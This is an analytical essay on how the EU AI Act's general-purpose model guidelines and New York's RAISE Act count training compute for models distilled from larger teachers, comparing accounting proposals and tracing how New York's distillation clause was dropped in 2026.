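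The Commission had more freedom at the lower threshold, because it chose the figure of 10^23 itself and the Act's phrase "cumulative amount" applies only to the upper threshold. The Commission does not explain the difference, but it says elsewhere in the guidelines that it wanted a test that is easy to check, since many organisations have to work out whether they provide a general-purpose model. A small developer can calculate its own training compute much more easily than the compute used to produce a dataset it obtained from someone else.

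Under this count, the invented student stays below the threshold however much text the teacher wrote or discarded. A model of its size could train on about 2.1 trillion tokens of teacher text before crossing the threshold. This looks odd beside one of the Commission's own examples, an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters that reached 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The compute criterion indicates that this model is general-purpose but not that the student is, even though the student has 13 times as many parameters and may well be more capable.

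The Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose, but it describes these cases as exceptional. If most developers come to make small models by distillation, the Commission will have to apply the exception routinely.

The two counts can also conflict for the same model. Suppose the company filters the teacher's text so heavily that the student's cumulative total exceeds 10^25. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities only in general-purpose models, and the student's own 4.8 × 10^22 does not indicate that it is one. The Commission would have to show that the student is general-purpose before relying on the presumption.

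The law firm DLA Piper understood the lower threshold differently. Its *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that anyone who distils or quantises a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take the original model's compute into account. Smaller variants of a general-purpose model would then always be general-purpose models too. This is right for quantisation, which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory.

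DLA Piper's claim is wrong for a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs. The teacher's training updated the teacher's parameters, not the student's, so it falls outside the count in paragraph 118, and paragraph 122 explicitly excludes it from the cumulative count. DLA Piper may have had paragraph 23 in mind, where the Commission mentions distillation while explaining that a provider's later work on a model is part of that model's lifecycle. That passage concerns which model the duties apply to and does not change the compute count.

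### Logits and published datasets

The guidelines are harder to apply when the teacher scores existing text instead of writing new text, but scoring probably still counts toward the upper threshold. A provider might argue that it does not, because paragraph 120 refers to forward passes that generate synthetic data. However, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, which are data that the teacher produced. Even if those probabilities did not count as synthetic data, the general rule in paragraph 119 would cover the scoring, and paragraph 122 excludes only the compute used to train the parent, not the compute used to run it.

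At the lower threshold, scoring might count even though writing text does not. When a student trains on logits, each update depends on the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher's forward pass arguably contributes directly to it. A provider could answer that stored probabilities are training data like any other. This is less convincing for on-policy distillation, where the teacher must score text the student has just written. If the Commission counted scoring, the invented student would reach 8.5 × 10^23 and pass the 10^23 line, while a student trained on text from the same teacher, using the same amount of compute, would remain below it.

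The exemption for public data gives providers a more obvious way to avoid counting compute. Under paragraph 122, a provider need not count the compute behind synthetic data that is publicly accessible, regardless of who generated the data or when or why they published it. On a literal reading, a company could generate a dataset, put it online and then train its model on it without counting the compute used to generate it. The company would not have to count discarded data either, because that duty applies only to data that is not publicly accessible.

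This would make little difference for the original invented student, since 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP is far below the upper threshold. If the company instead used the same teacher to write 10 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion parameters, training the student would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text would take 8 × 10^24. The total would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP with a private dataset, which is above the threshold, but only 6 × 10^24 with a public one.

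A company that did this would give its competitors a dataset that had cost a lot to produce, which will deter many companies. There is also a good legal argument against the manoeuvre. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reasoning fits a developer who collects web pages and cannot tell which ones a model wrote, but not a company that generated the dataset itself and knows what is in it. Recital 111 also includes synthetic data generation without any exception for public data. The Commission could close the gap by limiting the exemption to data that the provider neither generated nor commissioned.

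### Teachers that never reach the market

Leaving out the teacher's training compute is easier to accept if the law already regulates the teacher. The hypothetical teacher was trained with three times the threshold compute, so a company that sold access to it in the EU would have to assess and mitigate its risks. But the company might keep the teacher for internal use and sell only the student.

It is uncertain whether the Act would then apply to the teacher. The duties normally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company could therefore describe its teacher as a development tool. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others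 and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

In its general FAQ, the European Commission treats using a model internally as placing it on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties. A regulator could argue that this covers the teacher, because the company could not have made the student without it. The company would reply that the teacher was essential for developing the student but plays no part in providing it to customers. The regulator's case looks stronger if the teacher keeps producing data for new versions of the student than if the company used it once and deleted it.

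If the company's argument succeeded, a product on the EU market could gain much of the ability of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company might not have to notify the Commission of either model. The Commission might not learn that the teacher existed. According to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, providers must disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and identify those models. But this duty applies to providers of general-purpose models, and the hypothetical student used too little compute to suggest that it is one. The Commission's remaining option would be to designate the student as posing systemic risk despite its low compute.

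### Why leave out the parent?

The Commission gives no reason in the guidelines for excluding the parent's training, although it held a public consultation and took advice from experts, including a pool set up by its Joint Research Centre, before publishing them.

The wording of the Act gives this argument some support. Article 51(2) concerns computation used for a model's own training, and recital 111 concerns activities intended to improve that model. A company that trains a teacher to sell access to it intends to improve the teacher, whatever other developers later do with its outputs. The argument fails for a teacher that a company builds only to train students, because the company is then training the teacher to enhance the students' capabilities, which the recital seems to cover. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and paragraph 122 looks most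 vulnerable to challenge here.

Practicality is a better reason when the teacher belongs to another company. The student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher and could hardly estimate it to within 30%. However, developers have a similar problem with generation compute. In the April draft, the European Commission acknowledged that a provider might not know how much compute produced data from another developer's model, or how many outputs someone had discarded. It proposed to accept reasonable estimates, so it evidently did not think missing information always required an exemption. Practicality also cannot explain why a company may leave out a teacher whose training compute it knows precisely.

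A rule that counted the teacher's training compute would also need a reason to stop there. The teacher may have been trained on the output of an earlier teacher, and that one on the output of another, while the web text used to train all of them includes the output of many other models. The Commission excludes the training of reward models as well, so its boundary is consistent. It counts work on the student and its private data, but not the training of other models that help with that work. Developers often train a reward model specifically for the model in question, so the Commission evidently accepts this boundary even where no other model benefits.

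The evidence on capability also favours leaving out at least part of the parent's training, since the results of Busbridge and colleagues imply that the full sum overstates what a student can do. But it gives little support to counting generation compute instead. Generation compute depends on the teacher's size and on how much text the company discards, and neither reliably measures what the student learns. If the invented company had generated the same amount of text with a dense teacher of 4 billion parameters, the size that did so well in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, generation would have taken a hundredth of the compute, and the student might have been no worse.

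A count that includes the compute used to generate training data therefore records the effort spent on a particular student better than it estimates the student's ability. Its main advantage is that a company that generates its own data can calculate it. The case for excluding the teacher's training compute is reasonable when the teacher is another company's model or is itself subject to the Act. The case is much weaker when the teacher is the company's own unreleased model, because the company knows how much compute it used to train the model, and it may be the only one to have assessed the model's risks.

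### Whether the rule has changed

The Commission's published documents show no change to the guidelines or the 10^25 threshold between July 2025 and August 2026. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the edition of 18 July 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still said that the Commission had the power to change the threshold, and reported no change.

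The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, does not seem to have changed the threshold either. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists its main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create intimate images of people without their consent, but none concerns compute. The law firm's account of the guidelines on general-purpose models describes the 10^23 criterion from July 2025. It gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, which might suggest a new edition, but the official page contradicts those dates.

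The Commission notes in paragraph 122 that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so it could remove the one for parent models without amending the Act. Meyers and colleagues want the Commission to reconsider compute thresholds altogether, partly because advances in distillation may quickly make them a poor proxy for risk.

Companies may get answers about logits or unreleased teachers in private before any court rules on these questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

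## Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total

The European Commission leaves a teacher's training compute out of the student's total. A regulator who wanted to put some of it back could use this formula:

C = C_S + C_G + w × C_T

C_S is the compute used to train the student, including any base model it starts from. C_G is the compute the teacher uses to produce the training data, and C_T is the compute used to train the teacher. The share w ranges from 0, which gives the generation-inclusive count, to 1, which adds all of the teacher's training compute. If a student has several teachers, the formula includes C_G and w × C_T for each one.

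For the hypothetical student with 8 billion parameters, C_S and C_G total 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while C_T is 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The student exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP if w is above about 0.31, so its legal status depends almost entirely on the regulator's choice of w.

Busbridge and colleagues use nearly the same formula to plan distillation. Without some refinements for small models, it is:

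C ≈ 6N_S D_S + δ_L × 2N_T D_S + δ_P × 6N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens used to train them. δ_L and δ_P each range from 0 to 1, and δ_P plays the same role as w. A company that already owns a teacher sets δ_P to 0, because it has already spent that compute. A company that has to train a teacher for a single student sets δ_P to 1. This is a sensible way to decide whether distillation is worth the money, but a regulator wants to know how capable the student is, and that does not depend on whether the teacher already existed.

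### Proposals for counting the teacher

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. It therefore hardly mattered whether a law also counted other training steps. As developers rely more on distillation and other steps after pre-training, researchers have had to work out which of these steps to count.

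Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, come closest to setting w at 1. They want developers to count all the compute they spend on a project, including work that a narrow rule would miss, such as training a teacher for distillation. They expect developers to move compute into whatever activities a law exempts. Their main example is DeepSeek, which put the direct cost of developing its V3 model at under $6 million. That figure excluded the training of R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from.

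They would exempt resources that a developer gets for free from someone else, such as an open-weight model or a public dataset. They argue that the compute behind these resources is often impossible to trace, and that anyone can already use them. So w is 1 for the developer's own teacher and 0 for someone else's open-weight teacher. If the developer pays to query a closed model, the rule seems to cover only the compute used to answer the queries, which the developer may estimate.

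Casper and colleagues note that a developer could abuse the exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it as a free resource. They therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before work on the new model began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so two firms cannot avoid the count by having one train the teacher and the other train the student.

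The time limit still leaves a loophole. If the hypothetical company published its teacher, waited seven months and then started on the student, the student's total would fall from 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 8.5 × 10^23, even though the student would be identical. Competitors could use the teacher in the meantime, which would deter many companies, but a company with an ageing teacher would lose less by publishing it.

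Casper and colleagues contrast their approach with the 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies. They say it recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches of development. A teacher trained in a separate run would presumably not count. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use such a rule to hide much of their work. Both sides have interests here. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, while Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and funds his two co-authors.

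*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, seems at first to support counting the teacher's training compute. It recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to a model's parameter updates, unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. Its list of what to count includes distillation from a teacher's "soft labels", meaning the teacher's output probabilities.

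However, they say that if the teacher is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change, only its forward passes count. They would include the teacher's training only when two models train each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one model produces samples and the other learns to tell them from real data. For an ordinary teacher, w is therefore 0. They would also exclude the compute a teacher uses to generate text, because the developer can store the text and use it to train any number of models. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, and the Commission followed the recital.

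Erben and colleagues' distinction between probabilities and text is hard to defend. They would count the probabilities because they consider them specific to the student and difficult to reuse. That is true of on-policy distillation, but a teacher's probabilities for existing web pages do not depend on the student. Busbridge and colleagues include a scenario in which a company stores a teacher's logits and reuses them for many students. Erben and colleagues list the treatment of distillation among the problems that still need work, so their position may not be final.

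They give two reasons against setting w above 0. First, they argue that even with complete records, it would be extremely difficult to work out how much an auxiliary model's training compute had improved the data it produced. Second, they think a rule should treat companies that generate their own synthetic data the same as companies that obtain it elsewhere. Under the proposal by Casper and colleagues, two identical students could have totals that differ by a factor of 36 because one company owned its teacher and the other downloaded it.

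Casper and colleagues could reply that an open-weight teacher's abilities are already available to everyone, whereas a company's private teacher may be far more capable. This is a good answer if the private teacher is ahead, but it does not justify adding the compute of an older in-house teacher that is no better than current open-weight models.

Pistillo and Villalobos also regard distillation as a loophole, but neither of their remedies adds the teacher's compute to the student's. One is to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold, and the other is their tenfold allowance for distilled models.

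Much of their evidence for the tenfold figure compares students with their teachers. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and a distilled version of the language model BERT was 7.5 times smaller than the original. Since a student may be weaker than its teacher, these comparisons do not show how much compute the student would have needed to reach its own level without a teacher. They also cite a more relevant experiment, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

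The table applies the three proposals to the invented student.

| Proposal | Type of teacher | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | The company's own unpublished model | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues | Another company's open-weight model | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Erben and colleagues | A frozen model that scores existing text | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Erben and colleagues | A frozen model that writes text | 4.8 × 10^22 |
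| Pistillo and Villalobos | Any model, with a tenfold correction | 4.8 × 10^23 |

### One teacher with several students

Suppose the company trains ten such students from the same teacher, generating new text for each, and the regulator sets w at 1. Each student's total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The ten totals add up to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times the compute the company used for the teacher and all ten students together.

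Counting the teacher's training compute again for each student greatly exaggerates the company's resources, so it is a mistake if the regulator wants to measure those. It is reasonable if the regulator uses compute as a proxy for capability, because each student learned from the whole teacher. The EU already counts compute this way for models built from another model's weights.

To avoid the double counting, a regulator could divide the teacher's compute equally among its students. With ten students, w would be 0.1 and each total would fall to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. But the company could then easily get under the threshold by making more students. With three students, each total is about 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Adding a fourth would lower all four totals to 8.3 × 10^24, even if the fourth were useless and the other three were as capable as before.

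Equal sharing also makes each student's total unstable. When the company releases its first student, it and the regulator may not know how many others will follow. The company would have to keep a register of every model that learned from the teacher and recalculate all the totals whenever it added one. If it also sold access to the teacher, it could argue that its customers should account for part of the compute, and the students' share would shrink again.

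Results from Busbridge and colleagues suggest that this problem arises mainly with teachers that have other uses. They estimated how a company should divide its compute budget if it has to train a teacher for just one student. For students with at least about 10 billion parameters and budgets of 10^25 FLOP or more, the best division was roughly equal between training the teacher, running it and training the student. Setting w at 1 would then raise the generation-inclusive count by only about half. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the budgets are far larger than any in their experiments.

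In the invented example, by contrast, the teacher's training makes up 97% of the full total. Adding the teacher's compute therefore has the greatest effect when the company had other reasons to train the teacher.

### Small amounts of teacher data

If the weight w on the teacher's training compute is fixed, a student's total hardly depends on how much it learned from the teacher. Suppose a company fine-tunes a finished 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 traces from the hypothetical teacher, each 4,000 tokens long. The teacher uses about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP to generate them. If w is 1, the company must also add 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the teacher's training, nearly two million times the compute used to generate the traces. It would add the same amount for training if the teacher had generated a trillion tokens.

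The problem gets worse when several models contribute. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer. Its creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute. A developer who used this dataset for a light final round of training would have to find and add 17 figures, each possibly larger than the compute used to train its own model.

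They also describe how the Allen Institute for AI used answers from a pool of other models in the preference training of its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Adding the training compute of every model in the pool to Tülu's total would be disproportionate to a three-point gain.

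Developers who train on web pages also use model-written text without knowing which model wrote it, or even that a model did. If any amount of this text were enough to add the teacher's compute to the student's total, almost every new language model would inherit the compute of every popular chatbot. A workable rule would have to exempt text that a developer collects from the public web, as Casper and colleagues and the European Commission both do in different ways.

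### Teachers that had teachers

Many teachers have themselves learned from other models. If C_T includes the compute of the teacher's own teachers, each student's total includes the training compute of every earlier model in the chain.

Suppose a company releases one model a year, with each serving as the teacher for the next. It uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP on each model, including the compute to run the teacher. If each student inherits its teacher's full total (w = 1), the totals are 4 × 10^24 in the first year, 8 × 10^24 in the second and 1.2 × 10^25 in the third. The third model passes the EU threshold of 10^25, although the company used less than half that amount on each model. If w is 0.5, the totals approach 8 × 10^24 and never reach the threshold. For any w below 1, they approach 4 × 10^24 / (1 − w), which is above 10^25 when w is greater than 0.6. A regulator would struggle to justify choosing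 0.5 over 0.7, but this company's models would eventually face the stricter duties only under the higher value.

Ancestry can also run in a circle. V3 learned from R1, as Casper and colleagues note, but DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. Suppose that a are the operations specific to V3, b are those specific to R1, and each model's total includes the other's:

Total(V3) = a + Total(R1)

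Total(R1) = b + Total(V3)

Putting the second equation into the first gives Total(V3) = a + b + Total(V3), which no finite number satisfies.

A developer can avoid this circularity by listing training runs instead of models and counting each run once. DeepSeek first pre-trained a base model, then trained V3 and R1 in separate steps. For merged models, Erben and colleagues similarly recommend counting a shared base once and then adding the compute specific to each version. A developer would need to record every run, the weights it started from and the models whose outputs it used.

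Counting this way also makes DeepSeek a weaker example of hidden compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that the later stages of R1's training used about 20% of its total compute. If the version of R1 that taught V3 also started from V3's base model, the other 80% is already in V3's count. Adding R1 would then increase V3's total by about a quarter, plus the compute used to generate the data. Casper and colleagues are still right that DeepSeek's figure left work out, and they would also include failed experiments.

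### Counting only part of the teacher

A regulator could try to fix these problems by adding the teacher's compute only when teacher-generated data exceeds a minimum share of the student's training data, by ignoring earlier generations of teachers, or by making w reflect the teacher's contribution.

Two proposals suggest where a minimum might lie, although neither concerns teacher data. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it takes more than 15% of the model's original training compute. They calculate that about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error by 2%, the smallest improvement they can confidently distinguish from chance. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of training compute, because estimates of compute are uncertain by about that much.

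If a regulator ignored teachers that wrote less than 15% of a student's training tokens, stray AI-written text from the web would no longer add to the student's total. But companies could get under the cutoff by adding other text. The invented company could add 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text to the trillion that the teacher wrote, reducing the teacher's share to about 14%. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the extra training would cost about $200,000. The student's total would fall from 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^24, and the extra data would probably improve the student.

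A minimum share would also miss some of the most effective distillation. The Llama model that Wani and colleagues studied became far better at mathematics although distillation added only about 0.1% to its compute, so a minimum near 15% would not cover this case. To apply a minimum, a developer would have to record how many tokens came from each teacher at each stage of training, including repeated passes over the same text.

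If only direct teachers counted, the developer would need the name and training compute of each model that produced data for the student, but would not have to trace that model's own chain of teachers. If a teacher and the student shared a base model, the developer would still have to avoid counting the base model's compute twice.

This limit is easy to get around with an intermediate model. The invented company could use its 400-billion-parameter teacher to write a trillion tokens, train a 30-billion-parameter model on them, and have that model write the trillion tokens for the final student. Training the intermediate model takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating text with it takes another 6 × 10^22. With w at 1, the final student's total is about 2.9 × 10^23. Even if the regulator added the compute the large teacher used to write the intermediate model's training text, the total would be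 only 1.1 × 10^24, compared with 3.1 × 10^25 for direct distillation.

The student might not lose much performance, since a small teacher did about as well as a far larger one in experiments by Yang and colleagues. A regulator could ignore intermediate models that a company made only to reduce the count, but it would then have to trace earlier generations after all and judge the company's motives.

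Weighting by tokens would make w proportional to the amount of teacher data, for example by setting it to the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher wrote. For the invented student, w would be 1 because the teacher wrote all its training tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of web text and then on 20 million tokens of traces, w would be about 0.0000013, which would add 4 × 10^19 FLOP to the model's total. This method removes the sudden jump at a minimum share, and accidental use of teacher text would add very little compute. But it assumes that every token matters equally, and the Llama example shows that a small set of reasoning traces can have a large effect at the end of training.

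An alternative is to spread the teacher's compute over everything it ever writes, as an accountant spreads the cost of a machine over its working life. If the invented teacher wrote a trillion tokens for the student and 99 trillion for customers, w would be 0.01, and the student's total would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This would be a reasonable way to divide the compute, but the developer could not know the final value of w until it retired the teacher. A popular teacher would also add less compute to each student's total than an unpopular one, even if both taught equally well. The developer would need a log of all the teacher's output, including what it wrote for customers.

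A student trained on logits can learn from the teacher's probabilities and the actual text at the same time. Developers control the mixture with a number λ, where 0 means ordinary training and 1 means learning only from the teacher. λ may be a poor substitute for w, because it may not track how much the teacher contributes. Busbridge and colleagues found that setting λ to 1 gave results statistically similar to the best mixture.

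The most principled option is to set w by measuring what the teacher added. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the idea of "adjusted compute", the hypothetical amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without reusing a model. If C_A is the adjusted compute, the share follows from the earlier formula:

w = (C_A − C_S − C_G) / C_T

Suppose distillation made the invented student as good as an ordinary model trained with ten times its compute, the largest saving that Pistillo and Villalobos propose to allow for. C_A would then be 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than C_S and C_G combined, so w would be slightly negative. The generation-inclusive count would overstate the student's capability even without any of the teacher's training compute. The student would belong above 10^25 FLOP on this measure only if it matched an ordinary model trained with more than 200 times its compute.

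The value of w would vary with the test, though. Tang and Yang found that on-policy distillation usually passed on skills much better than facts, so w might be high for mathematics and close to 0 for general knowledge. To measure w properly, a developer would have to train a second student without the teacher's data and keep the test results for both. This would roughly double the cost of training. The developer could run the comparison on smaller models, but the regulator would have to trust that the result held at full size.

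Erben and colleagues doubt that even a reliable measurement would solve the problem, because nobody knows how to convert a capability gain that comes from another model into an amount of compute. The measurement also comes too late, because it requires a finished student. A regulator with good test results for the student could already base its decision on those. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds that depend more directly on capabilities, but accepts compute as a proxy until better methods are ready.

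### Checking a developer's figures

All these versions depend on developers honestly declaring which teacher models they used. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that auditors can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. These reports would work best for teachers trained in-house, since the company should have the training logs. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators protect employees who report violations and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A distilled student could easily stand out this way, but so could a model trained with good data or better algorithms.

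Researchers are also developing ways for outsiders to identify a student's teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that scores how closely a student matches each model on a list of possible teachers, using a set of prompts. A wide gap between the two highest scores suggests that the student learned from the top candidate. The researchers report distillation only if the gap is clearly large enough on two separate sets of prompts and both point to the same teacher.

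The method assumes that the student learned from at most one model on the list. If it learned from two, both might score highly, and the small gap between their scores could make the student look as if it had no teacher. A company's unreleased teacher would be on the list only if the regulator already knew about it and could run it. The test identifies a teacher but doesn't measure how many tokens it supplied, so it could not confirm a value of w based on tokens.

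The case for adding the teacher's compute is strongest when a company keeps a powerful teacher private and sells only the students. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model. But if w is 1 and the teacher is above the threshold, every student is above it too, so the regulator doesn't need to calculate the sum. The sum changes the result only when the teacher is below the threshold and the student's own compute and the generation compute bring the total above it.

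## Passing on legal status instead of compute

Under status inheritance, a student model takes on its teacher's legal status if the teacher is above the compute threshold and the developer trained the student on the teacher's outputs. A regulator needs to know only those two facts to apply the rule. Without a floor, such as a minimum training cost, the rule would also apply to a hobbyist's weekend experiment.

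Under status inheritance, the hypothetical student would face the EU's systemic-risk duties, as it would if the regulator added all the teacher's compute. But inheriting status avoids several of the problems with adding compute. A company with ten students does not have to divide the teacher's compute among them. Two models that learned from each other do not produce an equation with no solution, because a model either has the status or does not. The student's developer also needs to know only whether the teacher is over the threshold, which is often public when the exact compute is not.

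A drawback of passing on legal status is that the fifth student in a chain has the same status as the first unless the law sets a limit. If a regulator instead adds a share of the teacher's compute, distant ancestors count for less with each generation. Status inheritance also creates a sharp cutoff. A student whose teacher used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would face the EU's systemic-risk duties, while one whose teacher used 0.9 × 10^25 would not, even if the second teacher were more capable.

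### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed a rule of this kind in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. As passed, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. Paragraph (a) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Paragraph (b) added any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a paragraph (a) model, if the new model's compute cost was above $5 million.

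The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". It covered training on logits or text, but less clearly covered on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher scores it. Supervised learning usually means learning from examples with given answers, so a developer could argue that on-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning. The teacher also had to be larger than the student, so the definition excluded a student of the same size, however much it had learned. The Act did not specify how to measure size, which matters for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

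The requirement of similar capabilities is the most important part of the definition. If a model learned from a frontier teacher but remained much weaker, its developer had not performed "knowledge distillation" in the legal sense. This partly addresses the worry about small amounts of teacher data, since a few thousand traces will rarely bring a weak model up to its teacher's level. But the Act did not say which capabilities to compare or how close they had to be.

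The clause covered only one generation of distillation, because paragraph (b) referred back to paragraph (a). A student of a student was therefore exempt, so a company could have escaped the clause by using an intermediate model. A company could do the same if a regulator counted only the compute of direct teachers. Under the clause, it made no difference who owned the teacher.

The cost floor greatly narrowed the clause. "Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices. It excluded the cost of training the teacher, and probably the cost of generating text with the teacher, unless the teacher ran alongside the student during training. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter student would need about 150 trillion tokens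 to reach the floor, four times as many as the heavily trained small model in the European Commission's example.

So the clause would not have covered almost any small students, whose own compute understates their capability the most. In practice, it would have lowered the threshold for large distilled models from 10^26 to about 7 × 10^24. That is close to the 10^25 threshold that would result from the tenfold correction Pistillo and Villalobos recommend. But the New York figure would have risen over time, because $5 million buys more compute as prices fall.

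### Who would have had duties

Even a company whose student was above the floor did not necessarily have duties under the Act. The duties applied to "large developers", and a company qualified only if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

Suppose a company with no frontier model of its own spends $6 million distilling someone else's. The student is a frontier model under paragraph (b), but the company has no duties because it has spent only $6 million on frontier models. It would have to make 17 such students to pass $100 million. A company that has trained a paragraph (a) model has, by definition, already spent more than $100 million. It must also have a safety protocol and test records for each student above the floor before releasing it, and it cannot release the student if doing so would create an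 unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Some commentators overlooked the second test. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) calls the clause a trap and says that a start-up with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation would have to comply in full. That start-up would have been $95 million short of the large-developer test. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, may have encouraged this reading, because it lists the $5 million distillation figure among the criteria for a large developer.

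A smaller company could take on the duties only if a developer transferred the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model to it and kept none. The recipient then became the large developer, so a company could not avoid the duties by handing its distilled student to a subsidiary or selling it outright.

The $5 million floor moved during drafting. In an earlier version published by the New York State Senate, it was part of the definition of a large developer. Under that wording, every cheap student made by a company with a real frontier model could have counted as another frontier model. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill by the blogger Zvi, a reader explained why the change mattered with the example of a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and then had an intern distil an open-weight frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The example probably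 does not work, because the fund's specialised models would count toward the $100 million only if they were frontier models themselves.

Few models would have met the final wording. Zvi asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models had cost more than $5 million by June 2025. It answered that there were probably none, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. It predicted that by 2029 about six American companies would train frontier models and about six more would make distillations above the $5 million floor. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and this one is little help in estimating how many companies would have had duties, because those in the second group would still have had to spend $100 million before any applied.

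### How New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature later rewrite it. She has often signed bills in exchange for changes she wants, known as "chapter amendments", according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). She opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won some changes, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the text was still based on California's.

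Lawyers disagreed about what this meant for distillation. In National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker told companies with revenue above $500 million that models they had distilled from frontier models would still fall under the amended law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) described the two states' laws as identical in scope apart from a few qualifications, none of which concerned distillation.

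The statute settles the matter. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article that the 2025 Act had created and replaced it. The new article does not contain the word "distillation". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no second category. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same text, last modified on 3 April 2026. Jones Walker published its analysis on 2 January, a few days before the bill was introduced, and seems to have assumed that lawmakers would keep the old definition and change only the revenue test and the penalties.

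Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on about 19 March. Based on the dates alone, the clause may have been in force for about a week.

Neither Hochul nor the legislature gave a reason for removing the clause. In her signing memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That complaint could apply to a phrase like "similar or equivalent capabilities", but she did not mention distillation, and there is no mention of it in the amending bill's legislative findings. The clause most likely disappeared because lawmakers replaced the whole text with one based on a California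 law that never contained such a clause. If so, its removal is weak evidence that they considered status inheritance and rejected it.

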